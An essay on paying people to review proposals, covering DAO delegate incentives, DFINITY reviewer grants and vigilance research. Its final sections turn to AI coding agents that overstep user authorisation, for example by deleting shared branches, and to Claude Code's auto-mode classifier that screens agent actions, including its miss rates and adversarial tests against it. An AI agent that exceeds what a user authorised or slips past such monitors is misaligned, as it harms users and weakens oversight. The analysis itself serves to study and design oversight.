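The paid delegates' share rose partly because their own voting power grew by 17%, from 106 million tokens to 123 million, and partly because the total cast in an average on-chain vote fell from about 230 million tokens to 200 million. If the total had stayed the same, their share would have reached only 54%, so about half of the rise came from the fall in the total.

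Five large delegates joined around the time of the change, with 21.8 million tokens between them. That is more than the increase in the paid delegates' voting power. Any of the five who had already been voting regularly would have moved from the unpaid group to the paid one without adding any votes.

In October 2025, the programme also required delegates to vote in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council, which can act in emergencies, or lose that month's pay. Of the 47 participants, 43 voted, 38 of them early enough to avoid a penalty. Four lost their eligibility, compared with nine in the previous election. Tying pay to attendance seems to be a reasonably good way to get people to show up.

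### The scheme that replaced it

Frisson's *Rewarding Active Delegates (RAD) Program* proposed a simpler arrangement in December 2025. Each vote has its own budget, at first $5,000 to $15,000, which eligible delegates share according to their voting power, with each share capped at $300 to $700. To be eligible, delegates need at least 200,000 tokens. The original rules also required them to vote on 75% of the month's proposals and publish a reason for each vote within five days after voting closed. The scheme excludes AI agents and platforms that sell votes.

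Frisson's scheme pays delegates only if enough voting power takes part to reach the quorum. Votes against a proposal don't normally count towards Arbitrum's quorum, but the scheme counts them when determining payment, so delegates don't risk their own pay by voting against.

At $60 an hour, the $700 cap would cover almost 12 hours of reading. But a delegate earns the same amount by voting without reading, and the proposal measures cost-effectiveness in dollars per vote.

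The results from April to August 2026 cover everyone who enrolled, including those who earned nothing.

| 2026 | Votes | Enrolled delegates | Share of votes needed for pay | Share of possible votes cast | Delegates paid | Votes explained on time | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 4 | 34 | 75% | 64.7% | 14 | 68.2% | $20,000 |
| May | 4 | 36 | 50% | 75.7% | 30 | 48.6% | $52,000 |
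| June | 5 | 36 | 75% | 68.3% | 20 | 66.7% | $29,000 |
| July | 5 | 35 | 75% | 66.9% | 21 | 59.8% | $23,000 |
| August | 3 | 32 | 50% | 81.3% | 27 | 61.5% | $25,000 |

Over the five months, enrolled delegates cast 70% of the votes they could have cast, compared with 99% in the older programme. Much of the difference may come from who is counted. Among paid delegates alone, participation was 98% in June and 95% in both July and August.

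November 2025 provides a rough baseline for how often these delegates vote without an approved payment scheme. The older programme had ended by then, and members didn't approve the new one until 11 December, though Arbitrum DAO later paid for the November votes. Arbitrum DAO reports that participation was 79.55% in November and 91.18% in December. From April to August 2026, participation was higher than in November 2025 only in August.

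The new scheme has not clearly raised attendance, but the baseline is probably too high. Delegates may have expected to be paid eventually for November, and those who had skipped the November votes had less reason to enrol afterwards.

The number of delegates paid fluctuated mostly because the eligibility rules changed. From May, Arbitrum DAO's *RAD Eligibility Requirements Update* (2026) required delegates to vote on only half of a month's proposals, or 75% if there were five or more. Six more delegates were paid in August than in July, and Arbitrum DAO (2026) attributes most of that increase to the lower threshold.

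A monthly threshold can also remove the incentive partway through the month. In June, a delegate who missed the first two of five votes could no longer qualify for payment, even by voting in the other three. Arbitrum DAO (2026) reports that 75–78% of enrolled delegates took part in the first two votes and 58–69% in the last three. Delegates may have stopped voting once they could no longer be paid, although the later proposals may also have interested them less.

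Payment had no visible effect on some delegates. In July, five of the 35 cast no votes, and Arbitrum DAO's *Rewarding Active Delegates* (2026) suggested asking those who were repeatedly inactive whether they wanted to leave. Three delegates cast no votes in June, July or August. But 23 of the 32 enrolled in August voted on everything.

The scheme also recruited few people who had not been paid before. By February, 28 applicants had come from the older programme and nine were new, although the nine held about 36 million tokens, according to Arbitrum DAO's *RAD Update #2* (2026). Another 33 people from the older programme did not join. Three were barred because of their roles in the DAO, and 28 of the other 30 had too few tokens.

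The manager, SEEDGov, at first received a flat $5,000 a month to calculate the rewards, even for January 2026, when there were no votes, according to Arbitrum DAO's *RAD Bi-annual Transparency Report* (2026). From March, the DAO paid it per proposal instead.

### A reason that nobody checks

Delegates were required to publish a reason so that they would make informed decisions. But Arbitrum DAO's *RAD Update #3* (2026) concedes that nobody checked the quality of the reasons, and that a delegate could qualify by writing that they voted for a proposal because they liked it. A missing reason was also the most common cause of lost pay, and the scheme's operators called the rule "a pointless matter of bureaucracy".

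They were right about the inequality. A one-line reason takes about as long to write whether or not you've read the proposal, so f and w are nearly equal. One delegate still defended the rule, arguing that it nudges people to read before they vote and that "a marginal filter is still a filter worth keeping in some form".

From May 2026, delegates who didn't explain a vote lost 10% of their reward for it instead of all of it. The share of votes explained on time fell from 68% in April to 49% in May. Arbitrum DAO (2026) partly attributes the drop to the new rule, since delegates could now earn money without explaining their votes.

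The later months make the rule look less important. All four votes in April were off-chain, according to Arbitrum DAO (2026), and delegates explain off-chain votes more often than on-chain ones. May also included a Security Council election, in which only 35% of voters gave a reason on time. Among off-chain votes alone, delegates explained 68% in April and 64% from May to August. Cutting the penalty tenfold seems to have made little difference, though April is only one month. Perhaps the delegates who explain their votes would explain them anyway.

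In August, seven delegates voted on everything available to them but explained none of their votes. One of them, Camelot, received $1,350 of a possible $1,500, so it lost $150 by not explaining. The penalty is trivial for a small delegate. Lampros DAO earned $68.93 for its three votes that month, so it gave up less than $8 by explaining none of them.

Even a thoughtful reason may come too late to help, because delegates can post it up to five days after the vote closes, when it can no longer change anyone's vote. One delegate pointed out that comments are most valuable at the earlier stages of a proposal. An objection posted on the forum before the vote could still help stop a harmful proposal.

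Other DAOs also pay for activity. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) reports that in July 2026 it began a 90-day trial, funded with 90,000 of its tokens, that pays active delegates and the people who delegate to them. It says the reward depends only on activity and token balance, not on how a delegate votes. Delegates can therefore reject a proposal without losing the reward, but they earn nothing extra for reading it.

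Jupiter, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, rewarded members who locked up their tokens and voted. In June 2025, it suspended DAO votes for the rest of the year but said it would keep paying the rewards. Members had nothing to vote on during the suspension, so rewards paid for that period can't have bought any review.

### Paying for evidence of work

Arbitrum's older programme also paid for forum comments. An early version counted them, and Arbitrum DAO then proposed evaluating the feedback instead. In October 2025, the DAO still applied a multiplier based on the number of valid comments, which rose from 1 for a delegate with at most one to 1.2 for a delegate with five or more.

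Some of the paid comments were real review. L2Beat, a research group that was also a delegate, found an issue in a proposed software upgrade, and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum's software, responded directly. But the programme also awarded points for attending calls and for promoting an Arbitrum incentive scheme on social media. Two of the five contributors SEEDGov praised earned no points for feedback between August and October, and all of their non-voting points came from these other activities.

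Delegates with fewer than 500,000 tokens earned an average of 28 points each for feedback and other activities, compared with eight for larger delegates. Yet SEEDGov judged the programme's efficiency by tokens voted per dollar, which made spending on large delegates look 65 times as efficient. A small delegate who finds a fault in a proposal barely affects that figure.

The Internet Computer's grants come much closer to paying for examination. The DFINITY Foundation, which develops the network, pays outside reviewers to check proposals that change its software or the computers that run it. These grants are separate from the network's rewards for voting. DFINITY's *Voting Neuron Grants* offers two grants in each of seven subjects, for up to six months. They range from $250 a month for about 45 minutes of work a week to $7,500 a month for about 15 hours a week. That is $77 to $115 an hour if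 reviewers put in the expected time.

To be paid, reviewers must vote directly on at least 90% of the proposals in their subject and link to evidence of their work for at least 90%. DFINITY's rules require a summary of each proposal, a reason for adopting or rejecting it, and proof that the reviewer did the relevant checks. Large teams must show that at least three people did the checks separately. Code reviewers must also present and discuss a proposal on a monthly call.

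A call is probably harder to fake than a written summary, because other people can ask questions. But each reviewer presents only one proposal, so someone who examined that one thoroughly can do well on the call even if they barely looked at the rest of the month's proposals. The 90% rule also lets reviewers skip one proposal in ten, and they have a reason to choose the ones that take longest to check.

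Reviewers on a team can earn less than individual reviewers. A team gets twice the individual grant but has to provide three reviews, so three reviewers who split it equally each earn two thirds of what an individual would. CodeGov, one of the teams, said it often had four or five people reviewing the two most demanding subjects. With five, an equal split would give each person 40% of an individual's pay for the same work. Three reviews are worth paying for only if they are independent, and team members can easily read each other's reviews before writing their own.

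### What the grants bought

DFINITY's *Grants for voting neurons* reports that every grantee qualified for payment after the first review period, even though the reviews had many shortcomings. Most had no summary of the proposal, and some did not analyse the code changes in depth. DFINITY asked for improvements and had to remind reviewers to give a reason for approving or rejecting.

This leniency may have been sensible at the start of a new programme, but reviewers also learned from it that weak evidence was enough. How much work it takes to fake a review depends on what the payer accepts. If a review can qualify without an analysis of the code, a reviewer can skip the analysis, save hours, and still receive the same monthly grant.

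DFINITY was nevertheless very happy with the overall quality. It said that the reviews had started many debates and "helped identify errors". That is better evidence that reviewers examined the proposals than anything in Arbitrum's voting figures, because they could hardly find errors without looking. DFINITY did not say how many errors the reviewers found or how serious they were. It also did not report how often they voted to reject a proposal, so we can't compare their rejection rate with that of unpaid voters.

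The required format may have encouraged formulaic reviews. DFINITY asked reviewers to summarise every code change and compare its description with what they observed. This can reveal mismatches between text and code, like those in the previous section, but a careless reviewer can just paraphrase the description. Some participants complained that long confirmations of each description were mostly noise and buried the useful findings.

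Language models make this kind of evidence much easier to fake, because they can turn a code change into a plausible summary within seconds. Suspicion of this caused a dispute in the forum thread *Grants for voting neurons*. One reviewer argued that language models make people seem more knowledgeable than they are. CodeGov's founder accused that reviewer of a history of false accusations, including about CodeGov's use of such models. The dispute was not resolved in the thread, and it would be hard to settle from the reviews alone. A reviewer may use a model to tidy up notes from a thorough check, and the result could look just like a summary of code that nobody read.

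Paying for some reviews can also affect unpaid ones. Before the second season of grants began, one of the new subjects had no paid reviewers. In a discussion under *Voting Neuron Grants*, a member pointed to a proposal on that subject and said that nobody knew who was supposed to review it. Another member argued that reviewers should keep detailed findings private until someone paid for them, unless the findings were critical. That was only one person's view, but a company that pays for some kinds of review should expect people to ask why others are unpaid.

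### Rewards for catches in the laboratory

Arbitrum and DFINITY pay for votes and reports, so they can't show what happens when payment depends on finding harm. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter knows which cases contain a target.

Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked people to look for a familiar object in cluttered scenes. They varied how often the object appeared, how much people earned for finding it and how much they lost for missing it. As in other studies, people detected fewer targets when targets were rare, but a larger reward for detection restored performance. People's behaviour in every condition closely matched a model in which they choose the decision threshold that earns them the most, and they learned the best strategy quickly.

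This suggests that an employer could work out the bonus needed to reach a given detection rate, although prevalence had the stronger influence in the study mentioned earlier.

Reward has a weaker effect on the decline in vigilance over time. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues had earlier found that small rewards and penalties throughout a task improved overall performance but did not slow the decline. They suspected that participants lost motivation because they had less and less left to win or lose as the task went on, and followed up in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016).

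In a test of this, people received $18 at the start of a demanding ten-minute task. In one version, they lost a little of the money for each error. In the other, they lost all of it if they responded wrongly to one particular target, which always came near the end. Performance declined as usual in the first version but declined less in the second, especially among people who had already done the first.

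The timing of the stakes may matter as well as their size, since people's performance declined less when the full stake was still at risk late in the session. The task lasted only ten minutes and the benefit depended partly on practice, so it is too early to base a payment scheme on this result. But it is some evidence against the view that performance declines simply because people run out of mental energy, since the prospect of a loss doesn't supply any.

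In all these tasks, the evidence was on the screen, so a reward could only make people try harder or respond more readily. A bonus could also give a reviewer of agent actions a reason to read the script behind a harmless-looking command, but none of these experiments tested that.

### False alarms

If a bonus only lowers reviewers' threshold for flagging a case, they make more catches but also raise more false alarms. In the earlier example, the close readers' best threshold gave three catches when a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, and nine catches with 565 false alarms when a miss was a thousand times worse. If they gain 50 times as much from a catch as they lose from a false alarm, they make seven catches and raise 57 false alarms.

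Going from three catches to seven is worthwhile in most settings. If each false alarm wastes five minutes of a colleague's time, the four extra catches take less than five hours. The next two take another 42 hours, which is worthwhile if they prevent the loss of a production database but not if they prevent a few minutes of tidying up.

A bonus with no charge for false alarms would be a mistake, because reviewers would earn the most by objecting to everything, which takes no more examination than approving everything. Suppose instead that a catch is worth $2,500 to the reviewer, including the $2,000 bonus, and that each false alarm costs them $25. Their most profitable threshold would then give about eight catches and 100 false alarms, almost the same as for the reader in the first table who objects readily.

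The charge for a false alarm has to be small because harmless cases are so common. At $2,500 per false alarm, the reviewer would go back to three catches. In many workplaces, colleagues' complaints about delays probably already act as an unintended penalty for false alarms.

### Deciding what counts as a catch

When a reviewer stops a harmful action, no damage occurs to prove that it was harmful. In the branch-deletion example, the developer may say afterwards that they wanted the shared branches gone. The reviewer wants the refusal to count as a catch, and whoever pays the bonus has a reason to call it a false alarm. To decide who is right, someone has to examine the case at least as carefully as the reviewer did.

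Arbitrum had a milder version of this problem when it paid for the quality of feedback. In August 2025, its managers adopted a more objective evaluation method and restricted disputes to objective matters. Such changes make a scheme easier to run, but they also push it back towards paying for things that are easy to count.

Paying reviewers for every refusal would avoid the argument, but it would create a worse problem by rewarding them for rejecting harmless proposals. For example, a bonus for opposing defeated proposals would have paid Compound's members for rejecting the harmless bids of the two losing security auditors.

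People can also plant faults to collect the bonus for catching them. In many DAOs, anyone with enough tokens can submit a proposal, so one person could submit a faulty one and an accomplice could collect the bonus for finding the fault. A developer who both instructs a coding agent and approves its actions could do this alone, by asking for something dangerous and then refusing it. A bonus is therefore safer where reviewers have no influence over which cases reach them.

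The last problem is that when harmful prompts are rare, a reviewer can work carefully for a long time and earn no bonus. The reviewer in the example catches a harmful prompt about every six working days. If only one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, the same reviewer would catch nothing in about seven months out of ten, and the bonus would have to rise from $2,000 to $24,500 to make each close look worthwhile. Few people would keep checking for months to earn a bonus they had never seen anyone win. An employer could plant known harmful cases to reward catches more often, and could then also penalise misses.

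## Does handing review to a few delegates help?

A group doesn't need all its members to read every case. Take 100 members like the one in the earlier DAO example, where a careful reading cost $30 and caught 80% of harmful proposals. If one member reads every proposal and can stop the harmful ones, the group saves $800 per proposal on average. If the readers' misses are independent, a second reader saves another $160, a third $32 and a fourth about $6. The group therefore does best with three readers, since a fourth would save less than the $30 the reading costs.

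A delegate who reads proposals every week should get faster and learn what faults look like. A named delegate also has a clear duty to read each proposal, whereas one member among thousands can assume somebody else has read it.

A delegate's vote is also more likely to be decisive. In the earlier calculation, a member whose vote was decisive one time in a hundred gained 8 cents from reading a proposal. A delegate whose vote was decisive half the time would gain $4. That is still less than the $15 that a quarter of an hour is worth at $60 an hour, so delegation does little unless delegates have more at stake than their own tokens, such as a salary or a reputation.

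Delegation also leaves harmful cases as the same small share of the work, although a specialist sees more of them in a year than an occasional reviewer does. The radiologists described earlier were specialists, and they still missed 30% of cancers when cancers were as rare as they normally are.

The case against delegation is that everyone depends on the same few reviewers. If those reviewers stop paying attention, the people who delegated to them may not notice, and nobody else will be in the habit of reviewing cases.

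### Who the delegates are

*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) covers 48 votes at Uniswap between September 2020 and April 2022. Thirteen were binding on-chain votes and the rest were preliminary polls. The researchers listed the five addresses that cast the most votes in each one, 84 addresses in total. For every day of the period, they recorded how many votes each address held from its own tokens and how many from other addresses.

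On average, the largest voter supplied 46% of the votes cast and the two largest supplied 65%. Bongaerts and colleagues conclude that support from the five largest voters is usually enough for a proposal to pass. A binding vote also needed 40 million votes in favour, so five voters with a majority might still have needed others to reach the quorum.

These leading voters appeared to have little of their own at stake. Excluding the largest investor's address, they held an average of 444 tokens each and 1.4 million votes from other addresses. Some may have kept their own tokens at a second address, which the study would count as somebody else's.

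Delegators tended to favour people who had made proposals, especially proposals that reached a binding vote. Bongaerts and colleagues take this as a sign that delegation rewards merit. But at the time, putting a proposal to a binding vote required control of 2.5 million votes, so people may have been able to propose because they already had many delegated votes. The paper's estimate that proposers received 59 times as many delegated votes is also unreliable. It treats a multiple as a percentage, and the model's actual figure is about 5,800 times, which is too large to believe. In any case, writing proposals is a different skill from finding faults in other people's.

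Bongaerts and colleagues compare delegation to appointing an independent board member. The study found no sign that delegators moved their votes in response to particular proposals. We would expect this if people choose a delegate once and stop watching, but satisfied delegators would also leave their votes where they are.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in Uniswap, delegated votes to others, including several university blockchain clubs. In eleven binding votes the firm took part in, its affiliates opposed it only once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the firm was keeping control while appearing to give it away. But they also found that unaffiliated leading voters agreed with the firm about as often, so the affiliates may have shared a widespread view.

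### Do delegates want what their delegators want?

*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) set out to compare delegates' interests with those of the people they represent. The study collected posts from the forums of 14 DAOs and matched the posters to blockchain addresses, mainly by comparing user names. This left 15,259 posts from 391 addresses. A language model extracted keywords from the posts, and a statistical method sorted the posters into five groups by interest, such as finance or new technology.

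According to the paper's abstract, delegations are often out of line with token holders' priorities. That may be true, but the paper doesn't report how often delegators and their delegates fell into the same group, or any other rate of agreement. Agreement would also be hard to measure with the paper's method. The researchers identified people through their profiles on Tally, the voting website, which lists delegates, so people who delegate because they don't follow the forum would mostly be missing.

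Messias and Ide's blockchain records are more informative. By June 2025, 16 delegates held half of the delegated voting power at Uniswap, and 13 held half at Compound. Yet 92% of the assignments at Uniswap were token holders assigning their votes to themselves. Most of the delegates' voting power must therefore come from a fairly small number of large holders.

Delegation can't represent people who never choose a delegate, and many tokens have no delegate. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that only about 19% of Uniswap's tokens were registered to vote in September 2025. Of the 36 DAOs in their study that require registration, 32 had registered less than half of the eligible tokens.

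Gnosis, another DAO, solved its quorum problem by lending tokens to ten delegates. This improved on ordinary delegation because it didn't depend on thousands of holders taking action and because members later voted on whether to renew it. But ten people with enough borrowed votes will produce a quorum whether or not they read anything. A quorum is meant to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone, and lending votes meets the rule without bringing in more people.

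### Almost everyone votes on the Internet Computer

The Internet Computer, the blockchain network whose reviewer grants appeared in the last section, has gone further than most in making participation easy. To vote on the network's proposals, holders lock up their tokens for at least six months. Under its reward rules, the network sets aside new tokens for voters each year, starting at 10% of the total supply and falling to 5% by the eighth year. It divides each day's share among voters according to their voting power and the proposals they voted on. If the day's proposals have equal weight, someone who votes on half of them gets half of the full reward.

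Holders can choose other voters for each subject and have their own votes automatically follow them, as in the smaller DAOs described earlier. They earn as much for an automatic vote as for one cast after hours of reading.

Okutan and colleagues describe how a vote can end early once more than half of all voting power is on one side. In the 14 smaller DAOs they studied, which use the same system, decisions took 27 hours on average, although the default voting period is at least four days. Quick decisions are useful for urgent repairs, but they leave less time for anyone outside the main voting group to find a fault.

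At first, everyone's tokens followed the Internet Computer Association, a sister body of DFINITY, by default. Proposals needed a majority of all voting power, and too few people voted by hand to reach it. The DFINITY Foundation says it therefore waited until voting was about to close and then sided with whoever was ahead, bringing the default followers' votes with it. Turnout by voting power was high, but most of it came from a vote that added no judgement about the proposal.

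Technical proposals still worked much like this years later. In the forum thread *Periodic confirmation*, a member broke down the votes on two proposals to update the network's software. In both, 99.6% of all voting power took part. DFINITY owned 19.7% of the voting power, and another 70.4% followed it automatically. Only 9.5% voted independently of DFINITY.

The ownership figure is consistent with DFINITY's records. In 2022, the foundation reported 89.7 million votes out of 412 million, or 22%, and the forum member describes a gradual fall from about 23% to just under 20%. The number of followers is less certain, because the member inferred it from the jump in the public vote count when DFINITY voted. But even if that number were well off, DFINITY's decision would still settle the result.

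### Making people choose again

In late 2021, DFINITY's staff proposed two changes for "governance" proposals, which mostly ask for members' opinions on the network's direction. Tokens would no longer follow anyone on these proposals by default, and voting on one would count 20 times as much towards rewards as voting on a maintenance proposal. *Changes to governance proposals and voting reward weights (Proposal)* justifies the new weights on the grounds that the network was voting on exchange rates every ten minutes, and each of these automatic votes earned as much as a considered vote on a governance proposal.

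The new weights reduced an exchange-rate vote to a hundredth of a maintenance vote. On a day with four maintenance proposals and one governance proposal, the governance vote's share of the day's reward would rise from 0.7% to 79%.

Members approved the changes, which took effect on 15 February 2022. A community group had been submitting a test proposal every day and kept doing so for two more weeks. *Proposals to Increase Voting Participation on Governance Topics* reports that participation then reached about 45% of all voting power. A reply to Diego, in *DFINITY Foundation's vote on Governance proposal #56798*, puts the rise at 10% to 40%.

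Much of the rise came from DFINITY, which held 22% of all voting power. It had abstained on governance proposals since November 2021 and began voting again on about 21 February. By its own figures, turnout without it was at most just below 100 million votes, or 24% of the total. Other holders also responded, and their turnout more than doubled from about 10%. But the overall rise from 10% to 45% greatly overstates how many votes came from people who had decided to take part.

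A later episode shows that turnout can mislead. In spring 2022, DFINITY started using only about 59 million of its votes on governance proposals, so that it wouldn't overwhelm everyone else's votes. Turnout fell from 47% of voting power to 40%, then returned to 47% in mid-May. A forum member credited the rise to a campaign to educate voters. DFINITY replied that turnout had risen because it had gone back to voting with all its tokens on spam proposals.

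The higher rewards had created the spam. At the time, voters shared the rewards that non-voters failed to collect, so every extra governance proposal moved money from inactive holders to active ones. Someone began submitting about four pointless proposals a day at a cost of 10 tokens each. The DFINITY Foundation calculated in *Way forward on spam* that anyone with about 110,000 locked tokens could earn back the cost. Cutting the weight from 20 to 1 would raise that threshold to 920,000 tokens.

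Members voted for the cut, and the spam stopped. According to *Way forward on spam*, this was the first governance vote to win a majority of all voting power without default following, and it attracted people who had not been voting. They may have voted because the proposal affected their own income. The network later raised the weight back to 20, but it no longer gives voters the rewards that non-voters miss.

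Months after the reset, the holders of about half of all voting power were still not taking part in governance votes. They could have recovered their rewards by choosing someone to follow, which takes a few clicks. If people neglect a setting that pays them, they are unlikely to check how carefully their delegate reads.

They also don't seem to leave a delegate who often misses votes. By the forum member's count, DFINITY skipped 9% of governance proposals over a year and a half, and 28% of proposals about launching and funding new DAOs. Its followers earned nothing on those votes. Yet the share of voting power following it on these subjects rose from at most 2% to between 11% and 14%. These followers had chosen DFINITY deliberately, and may have valued its judgement more than the lost rewards.

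### The half-yearly confirmation rule

Since 2025, holders have had to show at least every six months that they are still there, by voting by hand, changing whom they follow or pressing a button to confirm their existing choices. If they don't, their voting power starts to fall, and it reaches zero a month later.

The DFINITY Foundation gave two reasons for the rule in *Increasing Decentralization & Reducing ICP Inflation with a Single Proposal*. Every holder would have to make at least one conscious choice, and regular reminders might lead some to choose differently. The foundation accepted that the rule alone would probably not spread voting power more widely, because holders also needed other competent voters to follow. It intended its reviewer grants to supply those voters.

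The network made the first cuts in March 2025. The forum thread *Periodic confirmation of following is released!* reports that it had soon removed 45 million votes, and a total of 66 million eight days later. The member who gave these figures thought the month of reductions was then about half over, and projected a final loss of 132 million, leaving 362 million. These figures imply that the original total was 494 million and that holders with about 27% of all voting power had not pressed a button in six months.

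DFINITY's own votes stayed at 99.3 million while the total shrank. Their share rose from 20.1% to 23.2% after the first 66 million votes left the total, and would reach 27.4% if one member's extrapolation is right. The starting share fits the earlier figures from both DFINITY and the forum.

The rule also removed inactive followers, which could have reduced the share of votes that moved with DFINITY. The same member compared three subjects.

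| Subject of proposal | Share voting with DFINITY before the cuts | Share about halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| Managing application software | 94.8% | 87.8% |
| Installing approved system software | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Managing the network's computers | 86.0% | 81.7% |

DFINITY's bloc shrank on two subjects and grew on the third. Another member argued that the third matters least, because the real review takes place earlier, when voters approve a new version of the software. The first drop came almost entirely from a few active holders, with 30 million votes between them, who stopped following DFINITY and cast their own votes. Without that change, the bloc's share would have stayed at 94.6%, so removing inactive holders made almost no difference there.

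A lower vote total also weakens security. With 362 million votes instead of 494 million, an attacker would need about 181 million for a majority instead of 247 million, or 27% fewer. The DFINITY Foundation had noted that it could accidentally gain too much power if too few other people locked up tokens or voted.

The rule probably stops lost or forgotten accounts from voting forever, but it is a much weaker check on delegates. A holder can press "confirm" in seconds without knowing how the delegate has voted, just as a developer can rubber-stamp a prompt.

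### A specialist team inside a company

A company could take approval decisions away from individual developers and give them to a few trained reviewers. These reviewers would have an advantage over DAO delegates because the company can make careful review their job and pay them for the time. But they would be worse placed to know what a developer's request meant. In the earlier example, the developer knows whether "clean up old branches" meant the shared copies or their own, while a security specialist has to ask.

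Large investors have a similar problem, and some divide the work. *Our voting first half 2025* (2025) reports that Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, voted on 87,399 shareholder proposals in the first half of 2025 and sided with the company's board 95% of the time. NBIM also reports that portfolio managers, who know individual companies well, joined the voting decisions at 533 companies that year, which made up 55% of the value of its shares. A review team could likewise consult the developer on the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

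The company should not count on its developers to check the team. They will notice when a review is slow, but they can't tell a harmful approval from any other until the damage appears. The DAO evidence suggests that delegators seldom react even to things they can see, such as missed votes. Someone outside the team should be assigned to re-examine some of its decisions and given enough time to do it. That person should not report to a manager who mainly wants the agents' work out quickly. Similar ties at Uniswap, where affiliates owed votes to a large investor, made it hard to tell whether the affiliates' agreement was independent.

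The team's mandate should also expire unless someone renews it. Six months seems a sensible start, though no study has compared intervals. The interval matters less than what the person renewing the mandate has to look at. In *Periodic confirmation*, members suggested showing how often each delegate votes yes or no on a subject and how long they take to decide, since some popular delegates voted almost instantly. Approval rates and review times have the weaknesses described earlier, so the person renewing the mandate should also see the results of the outside checks.

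Actions must still be reviewed after a mandate expires. The Internet Computer excludes inactive holders' votes from the total, so everyone else's votes count for more. If a company similarly lowered the number of required approvals when reviewers were absent, a change that normally needs two approvals could pass with one during the holidays.

Absence is a bigger risk for a small team than for a large group. If a company's only reviewer is away one day in ten, nothing gets reviewed on those days. Assuming absences are unrelated, having two reviewers, either of whom can decide, reduces that to one day in a hundred. A company that has three reviewers and needs two to agree will have too few on 2.8% of days. CodeGov, the review team described earlier, has a comparable arrangement. *NNS Updates 2025-06-13* (2025) explains that CodeGov's official vote follows the votes of its individual reviewers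 on six technical subjects. When too few reviewers are available, risky actions should wait, even though colleagues will complain.

Backup reviewers also need regular cases. A deputy who steps in twice a year has the formal power to refuse but gets little practice, which was the reason for creating a specialist team.

The number of cases limits how much delegating review can help. If a hundred developers each had 200 prompts a day, the team would receive 20,000. At two minutes per prompt, reading them all would take 83 people working eight hours without a break. A team of five could look closely at about 1,200, or 6% of them, so a person or a system would have to choose which ones.

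## Would people review better if they saw fewer cases?

An automated screen could choose which cases people see. Suppose it checks 10,000 agent actions, ten of them harmful, and flags eight of the ten along with 1% of the harmless actions. People would then see about 108 cases, of which 7.4% are harmful, 74 times the original rate. At two minutes each, reviewing these cases would take 3.6 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. At the same rates, the team of five with 20,000 prompts a day would have about seven hours of daily review to share.

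The screen also gives the reviewer a stronger personal incentive to look closely. With the earlier numbers, a close look still costs $2 but now returns about $30 on average instead of 40 cents. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer should object once the evidence is about 12 times as likely in a harmful case as in a harmless one, compared with 999 times before.

The drawback of screening is that nobody reviews the two harmful actions it misses. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful cases that reach them, they stop 6.4 of the ten. Someone who examined all 10,000 actions just as carefully would stop eight. Screening is therefore worse than equally careful review of everything, but better than unaided review that catches less than 64%, and Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6%.

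Even 80% may be optimistic. Targets that appear 7.4% of the time are still rare by the standards of the vision experiments, where untrained people could miss 40% or more. The harmless actions that a screen flags also tend to look dangerous, so reviewers find them harder to tell apart from the harmful ones.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check, which usually decides without asking a person. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead. So do edits inside the project, which the developer can inspect and undo later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. Its fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged.

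When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The developer has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the miss rate on the 52 real examples of overstepping mentioned earlier. The table applies those rates to our 10,000 actions.

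| Screen | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 (20%) | 100 (1%) | 108 | 7.4% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 0.7 (6.6%) | 849 (8.5%) | 858 | 1.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 1.7 (17%) | 40 (0.4%) | 48 | 17% |

The second stage lets one more harmful action through but clears about 810 cases, which would take people 27 hours to review.

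With 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The test may also underestimate the rate, because it left out harm that nobody noticed. Its examples came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with the 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that testers approved, and its block rate did not fall as sessions went on. Testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, so asking these testers to check everything it allowed would have added almost nothing.

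Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because people who use auto mode may give their agents different work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of those attacks to improve it, but auto mode also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic never had access to.

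Anthropic first made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. It is now the default for interactive terminal and code editor sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, which also warns users not to treat it as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations.

### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

The error rates depend heavily on which harmful actions a test includes. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an outside test ran auto mode with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 128 scenarios. These varied factors such as how many objects an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (115 of 142).

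It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions. That is 20%, compared with 19% of the harmful ones, so it could not tell them apart. Some actions skipped the classifier because they were in a lower tier, but the rates were also similar among those that reached it, at 30% of harmful actions and 32% of acceptable ones.

Anthropic's own analysis of the classifier's misses points to the same weakness. In most of those it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) may not mean that the agent can overwrite the shared history.

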